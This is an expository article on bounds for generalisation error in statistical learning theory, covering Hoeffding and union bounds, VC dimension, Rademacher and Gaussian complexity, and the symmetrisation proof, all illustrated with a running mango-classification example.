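# Rademacher complexity and covering-number bounds on generalisation error

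## Training loss, test loss and the gap between them

Rademacher complexity and covering numbers are two ways of measuring how rich a set of prediction rules is. Statistical learning theory, the mathematical study of prediction from examples, uses both mainly to limit how much worse a trained predictor can do on new data than on its training data. The theory goes back to the late 1960s, when Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis worked out when observed error rates reliably approximate true ones. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021), in *Deep learning*, describe neural networks with far more parameters than training examples that fit even noisy data almost perfectly and still predict well, which the classical results do not explain.

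A learning method chooses a predictor because it does well on the training data, so the predictor's training loss is a biased estimate, usually too low, of its loss on other data. Every result in this area starts from this problem.

### Risk, gap and excess risk

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) uses the example of a shopper who wants to tell good mangoes from bad ones before buying. The shopper measures each mango's colour, from 0 (dark green) to 1 (dark brown), and softness, from 0 (rock hard) to 1 (mushy), so each mango is a point in the unit square. The training data are n mangoes that the shopper has already bought, measured and tasted.

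A predictor f takes the two measurements and returns a label, good or bad. The hypothesis class F is the set of predictors that the learning method could return, or a set known to contain the one it returned. Here F might be all the rules that split the square with a straight line and label the mangoes on one side good. A loss ℓ(f(x), y) measures the error of predicting f(x) when the true label is y. The 0–1 loss, the usual choice in classification, is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one.

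The population risk of f is its average loss on new examples from the same distribution as the training data. The training risk, or empirical risk, is its average loss on the n training examples:

L(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)]

L̂(f) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The generalisation gap is L(f) − L̂(f). The excess risk of a learned predictor f̂ is L(f̂) minus the lowest population risk in F. Suppose the shopper's line mislabels 10% of the tasted mangoes and 13% of all the mangoes the stall will ever sell, while the best possible line would mislabel 12%. The gap is then 0.03 and the excess risk is 0.01. Bartlett and colleagues, among others, measure excess risk against the best predictor of any kind, which adds a term for how much worse the best line is than that predictor.

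The training risk is the only one of these quantities the shopper can compute. A bound on the gap is useful because adding it to the training risk gives an upper bound on the population risk. A small gap does not by itself mean that a rule is accurate. If half the mangoes are bad, a rule that labels every mango good has a risk of 0.5, but its gap is near zero.

All of this assumes that the training examples are independent draws from one distribution and that new examples come from the same distribution. None of the bounds below would apply to a language model that learns from The Wall Street Journal and then has to handle tweets, an example from Seldin (2025), *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*.

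### A predictor fixed in advance

Suppose the shopper takes a rule from a book before tasting anything: a mango is good if its softness exceeds 0.5. Each tasted mango then gives this rule a loss of 0 or 1, the n losses are independent, and each has mean L(f). Estimating L(f) is the same task as estimating the bias of a coin from n tosses. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of independent bounded quantities, covers it. For a loss in [0,1] and any t > 0,

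P[ L(f) − L̂(f) ≥ t ] ≤ exp(−2nt²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to a chosen failure probability δ and solving for t gives the usual form. With probability at least 1 − δ,

L(f) ≤ L̂(f) + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, ln(1/δ) is about 3.0. Dividing by 2n = 20,000 gives 0.00015, and the square root is about 0.012. If the book's rule mislabels 12% of the tasted mangoes, the shopper can be 95% confident that it mislabels at most 13.2% of all mangoes. The 95% refers to the draw of the sample, since L̂(f) varies from one batch of mangoes to another while L(f) is fixed.

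The guarantee tightens slowly, since halving the bound on the gap takes four times as many examples. The bound is 0.12 with 100 mangoes and 0.0012 with a million. Large gaps are extremely rare. With 10,000 mangoes, the probability that a fixed rule has a gap of 0.03 or more is at most e⁻¹⁸, or about 1.5 in 100 million.

### A predictor chosen by looking at the data

Now suppose the shopper's rule is a list of all 10,000 tasted mangoes with their labels. If a mango's measurements exactly match an entry, the rule returns that entry's label, and otherwise it returns "bad". Its training risk is zero as long as no two mangoes with identical measurements had different labels. If the measurements are fine enough that a new mango never exactly matches an old one, the rule labels every new mango bad. Its population risk is then 0.5, because half the stall's mangoes are good. With a training risk of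 zero, the formula above would give a limit of 0.012, which is too low by a factor of about 40.

Hoeffding's inequality is still true here, and the mistake lies in applying it to this rule. Nagarajan (2021), in *Explaining generalization in deep learning*, locates the error by considering, for each predictor f, the set of "bad" samples on which its training risk is far below its population risk. The inequality limits the probability of that set to δ. It gives no information about which samples the set contains, and the set can differ from one predictor to the next. A learning method may therefore return, for every sample, a predictor for which that very sample is bad. The memoriser is a case where this happens every time. Had the shopper made the list from last week's mangoes, the result would have been a fixed rule as far as this week's mangoes are concerned. It would have mislabelled about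 half of them, and its training risk would have been an honest estimate. (This is also why a held-out test set works.)

The same bias appears even without memorising whenever a method picks the best of many candidates. Seldin compares it to choosing an archer for a competition after one trial shot each: with enough poor archers, one of them will probably hit the bullseye by luck. Suppose a million rules each label mangoes by independent coin flips, and we test them all on the same 20 mangoes. Each rule has a probability of 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million, of labelling all 20 correctly. The chance that at least one rule does so is about 61%, but that rule still has only a 50% chance of labelling the next mango correctly.

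A predictor with zero training risk may still be good. The nearest-neighbour rule gives a new mango the label of the most similar tasted one. Its training risk is zero, the same as the memoriser's, but it may work quite well if good mangoes resemble each other.

### A finite class and the union bound

The standard repair is to demand a guarantee that covers every predictor the method could have returned. Suppose the shopper fixes a finite class F before tasting anything. The union bound is the elementary fact that the probability of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their probabilities. Give each predictor in F a failure probability of δ/|F|, where |F| is the number of predictors, and the probability that any of them fails is at most δ. Hoeffding's inequality with δ/|F| in place of δ then gives, with probability at least 1 − δ and for every f in F at once,

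L(f) ≤ L̂(f) + √( (ln|F| + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ).

Because this holds for all of F together, it holds for whichever member the method returns and however the method picked it.

For example, we can build a class of a million rules by putting 1,000 marks on the left edge of the mango square and 1,000 on the right. Each rule joins a left mark to a right mark with a line and labels the mangoes above the line good. With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, ln|F| is 13.8 and its sum with ln(1/δ) is 16.8, so the bound on the gap is about 0.029, compared with 0.012 for a single rule. The increase is small because large gaps are rare. A single rule has a gap of 0.03 or more with probability at most 1.5 in 100 million, so the chance that any of the million rules has such a gap is at most 1.5%.

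*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the logarithm as a description length, the information needed to specify one member of the class. Picking one rule out of a million takes about 20 bits. A neural network with a million 32-bit parameters takes 32 million bits, so |F| can be as large as 2 to the power 32,000,000, which makes ln|F| about 22.2 million. Dividing that by 20,000 and taking the square root gives about 33.

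An error rate cannot exceed 1, so a bound of 33 is vacuous, meaning that it is no better than what we know without any data. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) gives an error bound above 100% as the typical case and notes that classical bounds for large networks are often vacuous. It would take about 11 million training examples to bring the bound for this network below 1, and more than a billion to bring it down to 0.1. With 10,000 examples, the bound already reaches 1 for a network with only about 900 such parameters.

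A vacuous bound is still true, and it is no evidence that the predictor is bad. The term contains only |F|, n and δ, so for a million-parameter network it is 33 whether the network predicts superbly or has memorised its data. For some classes, no useful bound could exist. Seldin's example is a university with 2n students, a sample of n of them, and the task of predicting from a student's ID number whether their birthday falls on an even or an odd day. If F contains every possible mapping from IDs to even or odd, some member fits the sample perfectly. But at least half the students are not in the sample, and on those the predictor can only guess, so its population risk is at least 1/4. Here |F| is 2 to the power 2n, and the union bound on the gap is at least 0.83 however large n is, which is loose but correctly does not go to zero.

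### Uniform convergence

The finite-class bound is the simplest case of uniform convergence, a guarantee that training risk is close to population risk for every predictor in a class at once. Formally, ε(n, δ) is a uniform convergence bound for F if

P[ for every f in F, L(f) − L̂(f) ≤ ε(n, δ) ] ≥ 1 − δ.

Hoeffding's inequality alone has "for every f" outside the probability, so each predictor has its own small set of bad samples. Uniform convergence moves it inside, so a single small set contains the bad samples of all the predictors. Definitions of uniform convergence differ in two ways. Some bound the absolute difference between the two risks, which in the finite case only replaces ln(1/δ) with ln(2/δ). Some also require the same ε for every data distribution, as Sterkenburg and colleagues do, whereas Nagarajan fixes one distribution.

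Uniform convergence also controls excess risk. Let f̂ minimise training risk over F and let f* be the member of F with the lowest population risk. Then

L(f̂) − L(f*) = [L(f̂) − L̂(f̂)] + [L̂(f̂) − L̂(f*)] + [L̂(f*) − L(f*)].

Uniform convergence bounds the learned predictor's gap, L(f̂) − L̂(f̂). The difference L̂(f̂) − L̂(f*) cannot be positive, because f̂ has the lowest training risk in the class. Hoeffding's inequality is enough to bound the remaining difference, L̂(f*) − L(f*), because f* does not depend on the sample. For the million lines, the excess risk is at most 0.029 + 0.012 = 0.041 with probability at least 90%, since each of the two bounds fails with probability at most 5%.

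If F is infinite, ln|F| is infinite and so is the bound. This happens when the line may cross the edges of the square at any point, although the class is then hardly richer than before. Two lines that are very close together agree on almost every mango, so their sets of bad samples overlap almost completely, but the union bound adds their failure probabilities as if the sets were disjoint. For a countable class, a partial fix is to divide δ unequally. If predictor f gets the share π(f), and the shares sum to at most 1, then ln(1/π(f)) replaces ln|F|. This fails for lines with real-valued positions, which are uncountable and so cannot all get a positive share. Rounding parameters to 32 bits makes the class finite, but the bound then grows with every bit, including those that don't affect any prediction.

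Vapnik and Chervonenkis counted labellings instead of predictors. Infinitely many lines can divide 10,000 given mangoes into good and bad in only finitely many ways. A class shatters a set of k points if its members produce all 2ᵏ possible labellings, and the VC dimension d of the class is the size of the largest set it shatters. Straight lines with either side labelled good can shatter three points in a triangle but no set of four, so their VC dimension is 3. With p measurements instead of two, it is p + 1. Once n exceeds d, the number of labellings grows at most like a polynomial of degree d in n, so its logarithm grows at most like d ln n. *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* (2026) gives one version of the resulting bound, which limits the gap to √( (8/n)[d ln(2en/d) + ln(4/δ)] ), or about 0.16 for lines and 10,000 mangoes. This is weaker than the 0.029 for the million lines, but it covers all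 lines. For binary classifiers, uniform convergence over all distributions holds if and only if the VC dimension is finite. Bartlett and colleagues report that the rate √(d/n) cannot improve by more than a constant factor without further assumptions.

Those further assumptions give the later tools their advantage over VC dimension. VC dimension is a worst case over every possible placement of the points, so it is the same whether the stall's mangoes fill the square or sit in two tight clumps. It also depends only on which side of the threshold an output falls, so a score of 0.001 counts the same as a score of 50. Bartlett and colleagues show that VC dimension can be infinite even for a small two-layer network with a single adjustable parameter. The network's activation function differs from the common ReLU, max(0, x), only by a ripple that can be arbitrarily small. For ordinary ReLU networks,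 the largest possible VC dimension grows roughly as the number of parameters times the depth D, so a useful bound again needs many more examples than parameters. Rademacher complexity, by contrast, can be computed on the actual sample and from the real-valued outputs.

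## Rademacher complexity and its empirical, expected and worst-case versions

Rademacher complexity measures the richness of a hypothesis class by how well its members can match labels that come from coin tosses. Take n inputs x₁, …, xₙ and toss a fair coin for each, with σᵢ = +1 for heads and σᵢ = −1 for tails. Probabilists call these values Rademacher signs, after the mathematician Hans Rademacher. For a predictor f with real-valued outputs, the average (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢ f(xᵢ) is large when f is positive on the heads and negative on the tails. The empirical Rademacher complexity of F takes the highest value of this average that any member of F reaches, and then averages over all 2ⁿ outcomes of the tosses:

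R̂(F) = E_σ [ sup_{f∈F} (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢ f(xᵢ) ]

The supremum, sup, is the maximum over F, or the least upper bound if no member attains that bound. It is taken for each draw of the signs before averaging, so the best member can differ between draws, much as a learning method returns different predictors for different training sets.

### Two mangoes by hand

Suppose the shopper has tasted two mangoes, and rules now output +1 for good and −1 for bad. The formula depends only on the outputs for these two mangoes, so (1,−1) stands for any rule that labels the first good and the second bad. The four possible sign patterns are equally likely. The table gives the highest average each class reaches for each pattern, and the mean of those four values, which is the class's empirical complexity.

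| Outputs available in the class | Signs (+,+) | Signs (+,−) | Signs (−,+) | Signs (−,−) | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) only | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| (1,1) and (−1,−1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| All four patterns | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For predictors with outputs ±1, the average product of prediction and random label equals 1 minus twice the error rate on those labels. At a complexity of 0, the best rule in the class therefore gets 50% of the random labels wrong on average, no better than guessing. At 0.5 it gets 25% wrong on average, and at 1 the class can fit any random labels exactly. So Rademacher complexity measures how well a class can fit noise. It is a property of the class, so a single neural network with fixed weights has complexity 0 however large it is, because its predictions cannot be adjusted to match the labels.

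With more mangoes, a poor class loses this ability. For the two rules that call every mango good or every mango bad, the complexity is the average gap between the numbers of heads and tails, divided by the number of tosses. It falls from 0.5 with two mangoes to about 0.008 with 10,000. For the class of all possible labellings, which includes the memorising shopper's list, the complexity stays at 1.

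Unlike VC dimension, the empirical Rademacher complexity also depends on where the inputs lie. For example, the straight-line rules have VC dimension 3, but their complexity on four mangoes depends on the mangoes' measurements. If no three of the mangoes lie on a line, the rules can produce 14 of the 16 labellings, and for each of the other two labellings the best rule gets three mangoes right, so the complexity is 15/16, or about 0.94. If the mangoes form two pairs, with identical measurements within each pair, the complexity is 0.5.

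### The data, the distribution or the input space

R̂(F) describes one sample. The expected Rademacher complexity averages it over samples of size n from the data distribution, and the worst-case version takes the least favourable inputs in the whole input space X:

Rₙ(F) = E_{x₁,…,xₙ} [ R̂(F) ]

Rₙᵐᵃˣ(F) = sup_{x₁,…,xₙ∈X} R̂(F)

The learner can in principle compute the empirical version from the inputs. The expected version requires the distribution, which the learner normally doesn't know. The worst-case version requires knowing only the input space, for example that no input has a norm above 1. It is at least as large as the other two. For predictors with outputs ±1, it equals 1 whenever n is at most the VC dimension, because the predictors can then produce every labelling of some set of n inputs.

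The empirical and expected versions are usually close. If all outputs lie in [−1, 1], replacing one input changes R̂(F) by at most 2/n. Bartlett and Mendelson deduce from this that the two versions differ by t or more with probability at most 2 exp(−nt²/2) (*Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities*, 2002). With 10,000 examples, they differ by less than about 0.027 with probability at least 95%. A learner who doesn't know the distribution can therefore compute the empirical version from the sample and use it in place of the expected one, with little error.

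No such result ties the empirical or expected complexity to the worst case. *Rademacher Complexity* (Sutherland, 2025) shows that linear predictors f(x) = w·x with ‖w‖ ≤ B have empirical complexity at most B/√n times the root-mean-square norm of the inputs. This bound is exact when the inputs are orthogonal. Suppose 99% of inputs have norm 0.1 and 1% have norm 1. The mean squared norm is then 0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.0199, so the root-mean-square norm is 0.141. In the worst case, every input has norm 1. For n = 10,000, the bound is about 0.0014B on a typical sample and 0.01B in the worst case, a ratio of about seven. Since the complexity shrinks as 1/√n, the worst-case version would need about 50 times as many examples to reach the same value.

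With 100 inputs, about 37% of samples contain no input of norm 1, and the empirical value is then a tenth of the worst-case value. If the inputs instead follow a normal distribution, their norms have no upper limit, so the worst-case version is infinite, while the expected version is at most B√(E‖x‖²/n). Some proofs still rely on the worst-case version, including the one for smooth losses in *Optimistic Rates for Learning with a Smooth Loss* (Srebro, Sridharan and Tewari, 2010).

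### Origins and conflicting conventions

Probabilists had been multiplying data by random signs in proofs since the early 1980s. Koltchinskii (2001), in *Rademacher Penalties and Structural Risk Minimization*, proposed computing the resulting quantity from the training data and adding it to the training risk as a penalty when choosing between classes of different sizes. The usual penalties were based on VC dimension and had to hold for every distribution, so they were often much larger than the actual distribution required. Bartlett, Boucheron and Lugosi made the same criticism in *Model Selection and Error Estimation*. A related measure from that period, the maximum discrepancy, is the largest difference, over all functions in the class, between a function's average on one half of the sample and its average on the other. This is equivalent to using one fixed sign pattern with equal numbers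 of plus and minus signs.

In *Empirical Margin Distributions and Bounding the Generalization Error of Combined Classifiers*, Koltchinskii and Panchenko (2002) called the expected version the "Rademacher complexity function" and applied it to neural networks and voting methods. In the same year, Bartlett and Mendelson defined both the empirical and the expected version and worked out how complexity behaves when simple classes are combined into larger ones. The two papers use different formulas, and later authors have changed the formula again.

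All of them take the supremum of the absolute value |(1/n) Σᵢ σᵢ f(xᵢ)|, so a member that gets every sign wrong scores as well as one that gets every sign right. Sutherland describes the version without the absolute value as the more common modern one. With the absolute value, the single rule (1,1) on two mangoes has complexity 0.5 instead of 0, and the class containing (1,1) and (1,−1) has 1 instead of 0.5. The two versions agree if F contains −f whenever it contains f, as the straight-line rules and the norm-bounded linear predictors do. For outputs in [−1, 1], the version with the absolute value is at most 2R̂(F) + 1/√n, because after subtracting one fixed member f₀ from every member of F, the differences contribute at most 2R̂(F) and f₀ itself contributes at most 1/√n.

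Bartlett and Mendelson also use 2/n where the other papers use 1/n. The factor of 2 comes from the proof that links complexity to the generalisation gap, and they include it in the definition rather than the bound. With this definition, the class of all labellings has complexity 2, and their upper bound for linear predictors is twice Sutherland's. Putting a complexity computed with 1/n into a bound written for 2/n makes the complexity term half as large as the theorem requires.

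Authors also differ on which functions go into the formula. Koltchinskii's penalty and the textbook *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) use the losses of the predictors, while others use the predictors' outputs. For outputs ±1 and the 0–1 loss, the loss is (1 − y f(x))/2. The constant 1/2 is the same for every f and averages to zero over the signs, and in the other part −yᵢσᵢ has the same distribution as σᵢ. The complexity of the losses is therefore exactly half that of the predictors, and the class of all labellings has a loss complexity of 0.5. For a general Lipschitz loss, the two complexities are related only by an inequality involving the constant G.

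*Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* (2025) states the empirical and expected definitions in Lean 4, a proof assistant that checks every step from these definitions to the bound on the generalisation gap.

### Gaussian complexity

Gaussian complexity is defined like Rademacher complexity, except that an independent standard normal draw gᵢ replaces each coin toss. On two mangoes, the class of (1,1) and (−1,−1) has Gaussian complexity 0.56 and Rademacher complexity 0.5. For the class of all labellings, the values are 0.80 and 1.

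The 0.80 is √(2/π), the mean absolute value of a standard normal variable. A normal draw is a random sign multiplied by an independent random size with this mean, and replacing the sizes by their mean before taking the supremum cannot raise the expected value. For any class, Rademacher complexity is therefore at most √(π/2), or about 1.25, times Gaussian complexity, an inequality that Koltchinskii and Panchenko use. In the other direction, Bartlett and Mendelson show that Gaussian complexity is at most Rademacher complexity times a factor of order ln n. Some growth with n is unavoidable. If each member of a class outputs 1 or −1 on a single input and 0 on all the others, the Rademacher complexity is 1/n, because no member can match more than one sign. The Gaussian complexity is the expected largest absolute value among n normal draws, divided by n, which is about 4/n for n = 10,000.

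Gaussian complexity is useful mainly because normal variables have comparison theorems, such as Slepian's lemma. The lemma implies that if no two variables in one normal family differ more on average than the corresponding two in another, the first family's expected maximum is at most twice the second's. Bartlett and Mendelson use this to handle predictors with several outputs.

### Estimating complexity from random labels

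Rademacher complexity can be estimated by giving the inputs random labels, training on them, and recording how well the best predictor fits. Koltchinskii showed that computing the penalty is the same problem as minimising training error on a randomly relabelled sample, with a second minimisation to cover the absolute value. Averaging over many sets of random labels gives the empirical complexity, but for large n one set is enough. Bartlett and Mendelson prove that a single set estimates the expected complexity to within 0.027 for 10,000 examples. If the best straight line mislabels 48.5% of 10,000 randomly labelled mangoes, the estimate is 1 − 2 × 0.485 = 0.03. The 0.027 margin is almost as large as this estimate, so the method is coarse for classes this simple.

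The hard part is finding the best predictor. For norm-bounded linear predictors, no search is needed because the supremum is B/n times the norm of Σᵢ σᵢxᵢ. For straight-line classifiers, a computer can try the roughly 50 million lines through pairs of mangoes, but with p measurements the number of candidates grows like nᵖ. The textbook chapter *Rademacher Complexity and VC-Dimension* notes that the computation is NP-hard for some classes, which means that no known algorithm is fast in all cases.

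The output of a neural network is not a convex function of its weights, so gradient descent may stop well short of the best fit to random labels. The fit it finds is then only a lower bound on the supremum, whereas a guarantee on test loss needs an upper bound. If a network fails to fit random labels, its class may have low complexity, or training may have failed. Only a perfect fit determines the supremum, because the supremum cannot exceed 1. Large image networks often fit random labels perfectly.

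Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026), in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, trained an image classifier normally and attached an extra output layer that learned to predict a fixed random label for each image, without influencing the rest of the network. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the extra layer eventually predicted about 70% of the random labels correctly. It failed on the features of an untrained network, so normal training had made individual images easier to tell apart. Dropout and weight decay, two standard regularisers, both lowered the accuracy on random labels. This supports using that accuracy as a rough measure of memorisation, but the accuracy describes the features of one trained network and does not estimate a supremum over the class.

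The computation this search requires also matters for learning. Kothari and Livni (2017), in *Agnostic Learning by Refuting*, define refutation complexity as the number of examples an algorithm with limited running time needs to distinguish coin-toss labels from labels that correlate with some member of the class. Refutation complexity reduces to Rademacher complexity when running time is unlimited, because the algorithm can then compute the best correlation directly, but it can be much larger when the algorithm must run in polynomial time. Kothari and Livni prove that it governs how much data an efficient learning algorithm needs, although the learner they construct can need many more examples than the test it is built from. A test that works with m examples yields a learner that uses on the order of m³/ε² examples, where ε is the additional error allowed.

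Bartlett and Mendelson avoid the search by computing the complexity of a large class from that of the simpler classes that make it up. Suppose a predictor outputs a weighted sum of the predictions of the million lines from the finite-class example, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. There are infinitely many such predictors, but the average (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢ f(xᵢ) for each one is the weighted mean of the averages for the lines, so none can match the signs better than the best single line. The class of all such predictors therefore has the same Rademacher complexity as the million lines.

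## From Rademacher complexity to a bound on test loss

Rademacher complexity limits the generalisation gap of every predictor in a class at once. Write ℓ∘F for the loss class, the set of functions that take an example (x, y) to the loss ℓ(f(x), y), one for each f in F. If all losses lie in [0, 1] and the n training examples are independent draws from one distribution, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every f in F satisfies

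L(f) ≤ L̂(f) + 2R̂(ℓ∘F) + 3√( ln(2/δ) / (2n) ).

The last term, the confidence term, allows for an unlucky sample and does not depend on the class. For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05 it is 0.041. If the expected complexity replaces the empirical one, the confidence term falls to √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), or 0.012, the same as for a single rule chosen without using the sample, but the learner then needs a bound on the complexity that does not rely on the sample.

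For the 0–1 loss and outputs ±1, the losses have half the complexity of the predictors, so 2R̂(ℓ∘F) = R̂(F). The class of two rules, one labelling every mango good and the other labelling every mango bad, has complexity 0.008 on 10,000 mangoes, which limits the gap between training and test loss to 0.049. The class of all labellings has complexity 1, so the bound is vacuous.

The proof below follows the textbook chapter *Rademacher Complexity and VC-Dimension*.

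### One example cannot matter much

Let Φ = sup_{f∈F} [L(f) − L̂(f)] be the largest gap in the class. Φ depends on the training sample. Replacing one training example changes one of the n losses by at most 1, so it changes every L̂(f), and therefore Φ, by at most 1/n.

McDiarmid's inequality, which Colin McDiarmid published in 1989, applies to any function of independent variables with this kind of stability. If replacing the i-th variable changes a function g by at most cᵢ, then

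P[ g − E[g] ≥ t ] ≤ exp( −2t² / Σᵢ cᵢ² ).

Here every cᵢ is 1/n, so the right-hand side is exp(−2nt²), the same as in Hoeffding's inequality. Therefore, with probability at least 1 − δ/2, Φ exceeds its average by at most √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)).

Sutherland proves McDiarmid's inequality by revealing the variables one at a time and tracking the expected value of g. Revealing the i-th variable changes this expectation by an amount that lies in an interval of length at most cᵢ. The change has mean zero, so for any λ it multiplies the average of exp(λ(g − E[g])) by at most exp(λ²cᵢ²/8). The n factors together bound the average by exp(λ²Σcᵢ²/8). Markov's inequality then bounds the probability of a large deviation, and choosing λ to minimise that bound gives the formula above.

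### A second, imaginary sample

It remains to bound E[Φ], the average of the largest gap. The difficulty is that L(f) is an average over an unknown distribution. Imagine a second sample z′₁, …, z′ₙ from the same distribution, which nobody ever collects. (Sutherland uses the common name "ghost sample".) The population risk L(f) is the expected value of L̂′(f), the average loss of f on this second sample, so

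E[Φ] ≤ E sup_{f∈F} [ L̂′(f) − L̂(f) ] = E sup_{f∈F} (1/n) Σᵢ [ ℓ(f, z′ᵢ) − ℓ(f, zᵢ) ],

where ℓ(f, z) is the loss of f on the example z. The inequality holds because picking f after seeing the second sample can produce a difference at least as large as picking f for its average over all second samples.

Now toss a coin for each i and exchange zᵢ with z′ᵢ if it lands tails. The exchange multiplies the i-th difference by −1. Since all 2n examples are independent draws from one distribution, the two samples are exactly as likely after the exchanges as before, and the expected supremum stays the same. It therefore equals

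E sup_{f∈F} (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢ [ ℓ(f, z′ᵢ) − ℓ(f, zᵢ) ].

The supremum of a sum is at most the sum of the suprema, and −σᵢ has the same distribution as σᵢ, so the expression is bounded by a sum of two parts, one for each sample. Each part is the expected Rademacher complexity, hence E[Φ] ≤ 2Rₙ(ℓ∘F). This argument is called symmetrisation, and the factor 2 comes from the two samples.

We apply McDiarmid's inequality again to bound the expected complexity in terms of the empirical complexity R̂(ℓ∘F). Replacing one example changes R̂(ℓ∘F) by at most 1/n, so with probability at least 1 − δ/2 the expected complexity exceeds the empirical one by at most √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)). The complexity is doubled in the theorem, so this step adds two of these square roots to the one from Φ, giving the factor 3. By the union bound, both steps hold with probability at least 1 − δ.

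### Where the proof uses independence

McDiarmid's inequality requires independent examples, but each can have its own distribution. Symmetrisation also requires that exchanging zᵢ with z′ᵢ leave the joint distribution unchanged, and that the expected loss on the second sample equal the population risk.

Suppose the shopper buys one mango, which happens to be good, and enters it 10,000 times as if it were 10,000 mangoes. Any straight-line rule gives all the copies the same label, so the complexity is 0.008 and the theorem would limit the gap to 0.049. But the rule that calls every mango good has a training risk of zero and a population risk of 0.5. The proof fails at the exchange step because swapping one copy with one from a second such sample gives a sample containing two different mangoes, which this way of collecting data never produces.

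The argument also requires Φ to have a well-defined probability distribution, a condition that textbooks usually leave implicit. Φ is a supremum over a class, and if that class is uncountable, Φ may not have one. *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* first proves the bound for countable classes. It then extends the proof to classes whose outputs vary continuously with a parameter, such as the weights of a linear predictor, by replacing the parameter space with a countable dense subset.

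### The matching lower bound

The largest gap also cannot be much smaller than the complexity. For losses in [0, 1], and with the absolute value inside the definition of Rₙ, Bartlett and colleagues give

½Rₙ(ℓ∘F) − √( ln 2 / (2n) ) ≤ E sup_{f∈F} |L(f) − L̂(f)| ≤ 2Rₙ(ℓ∘F).

With 10,000 examples, the subtracted term is 0.006. If the loss class has complexity 0.1, the expected largest gap is therefore between 0.044 and 0.2. By McDiarmid's inequality, the largest gap on the actual sample is within 0.014 of its expected value with probability at least 95%. So if the complexity does not go to zero as n grows, neither does the largest gap, and uniform convergence fails for the class.

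The lower bound concerns the worst predictor in the class, which may not be the one the method returned. Suppose the shopper sets F to all possible labellings but always returns the book's rule, which labels a mango good if its softness exceeds 0.5. Some member of F is right on every tasted mango and wrong on every other, so the largest gap is close to 1, but the returned rule has a gap of at most 0.012 with 95% confidence. The lower bound also counts predictors whose training risk is far above their population risk, and minimising training risk gives no reason to return those.

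Bartlett and colleagues call it "crude" to replace the learned predictor's gap with the supremum. For classification, they show that this replacement loosens the bound by only a constant factor under the worst-case distribution, but it can loosen it by much more under easier ones. A single predictor that errs on some examples and not on others already has a gap of order 1/√n, so the supremum cannot shrink faster than that. The learned predictor's excess risk, however, can shrink almost as fast as 1/n if the class is simple and one of its members makes no errors.

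### Massart's lemma, sums and votes

To use the theorem we need an upper bound on R̂(ℓ∘F), and a few rules are enough for many classes. Massart's lemma covers finite ones. Let A be a finite set of vectors in n dimensions, each of length at most r, such as the output vectors of a class on the sample. Then

E_σ [ max_{a∈A} (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢaᵢ ] ≤ r√(2 ln|A|) / n.

Let t > 0, and let M be the maximum of Σᵢ σᵢaᵢ over A. By Jensen's inequality, exp(t E[M]) ≤ E[exp(tM)]. The exponential of a maximum is at most the sum of the exponentials, and for each vector a, the expectation of exp(t Σᵢ σᵢaᵢ) is at most exp(t²r²/2). So exp(t E[M]) ≤ |A| exp(t²r²/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives E[M] ≤ ln|A|/t + tr²/2. The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2 ln|A|)/r.

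Outputs of ±1 give vectors of length √n, so the bound becomes √(2 ln|A|/n). For the class of a million lines and 10,000 mangoes, it is 0.053. Adding the confidence term of 0.012 limits the gap to 0.065, whereas applying the union bound directly gives 0.029. Symmetrisation makes the complexity term exactly twice the corresponding term in the union bound.

F can be infinite because |A| counts only distinct output vectors. Straight lines can label n points in at most n² − n + 2 ways, which is 14 for four mangoes and about 100 million for 10,000. With 10,000 mangoes, Massart's lemma then gives a complexity of at most 0.061 for the class of straight lines, and a gap of at most 0.073, compared with 0.16 from the VC bound quoted earlier.

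Other rules follow almost directly from the definition. A subset of a class has no more complexity than the class. Multiplying all outputs by c multiplies the complexity by |c|. If a predictor is the sum of one member of F and one member of H, chosen freely, the complexities add exactly. Adding the same fixed function to every predictor therefore changes nothing, because a single function has complexity 0. (Bartlett and Mendelson, whose definition includes the absolute value, need an extra term of order 1/√n for that.)

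The set of weighted votes over some rules has the same complexity as the set of rules itself, as the example of the million lines showed. This also gives a bound for linear predictors w·x whose weights have absolute values adding up to at most B, when each of the p input measurements lies in [−1, 1]. Such a predictor is B times a weighted vote among 2p rules, each of which outputs one measurement or its negative. By Massart's lemma, the complexity is at most B√(2 ln(2p)/n). For B = 1 and n = 10,000, this bound is 0.054 with a million measurements and 0.055 with two million.

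### Contraction

The theorem contains the complexity of the losses, whereas these rules mostly concern the predictors. The contraction lemma connects the two. If the loss is G-Lipschitz, so that for every label it changes by at most G times the change in the prediction, then

R̂(ℓ∘F) ≤ G·R̂(F).

The proof replaces the loss by the prediction one example at a time. Fix the signs of all examples except x₁, and let A(f) be the sum of their terms. Write φ(u) for the loss at x₁ when the prediction is u. Averaging over the two values of σ₁ gives

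½ sup_{f,f′} [ φ(f(x₁)) − φ(f′(x₁)) + A(f) + A(f′) ] ≤ ½ sup_{f,f′} [ G|f(x₁) − f′(x₁)| + A(f) + A(f′) ].

We can drop the absolute value because exchanging f and f′ flips the sign of the difference and changes nothing else. This leaves the average over σ₁ of sup_f [σ₁G f(x₁) + A(f)], where G f(x₁) has replaced the loss at x₁. Repeating this step for the other n − 1 examples completes the proof. The function φ may differ between examples, so it can depend on each example's label.

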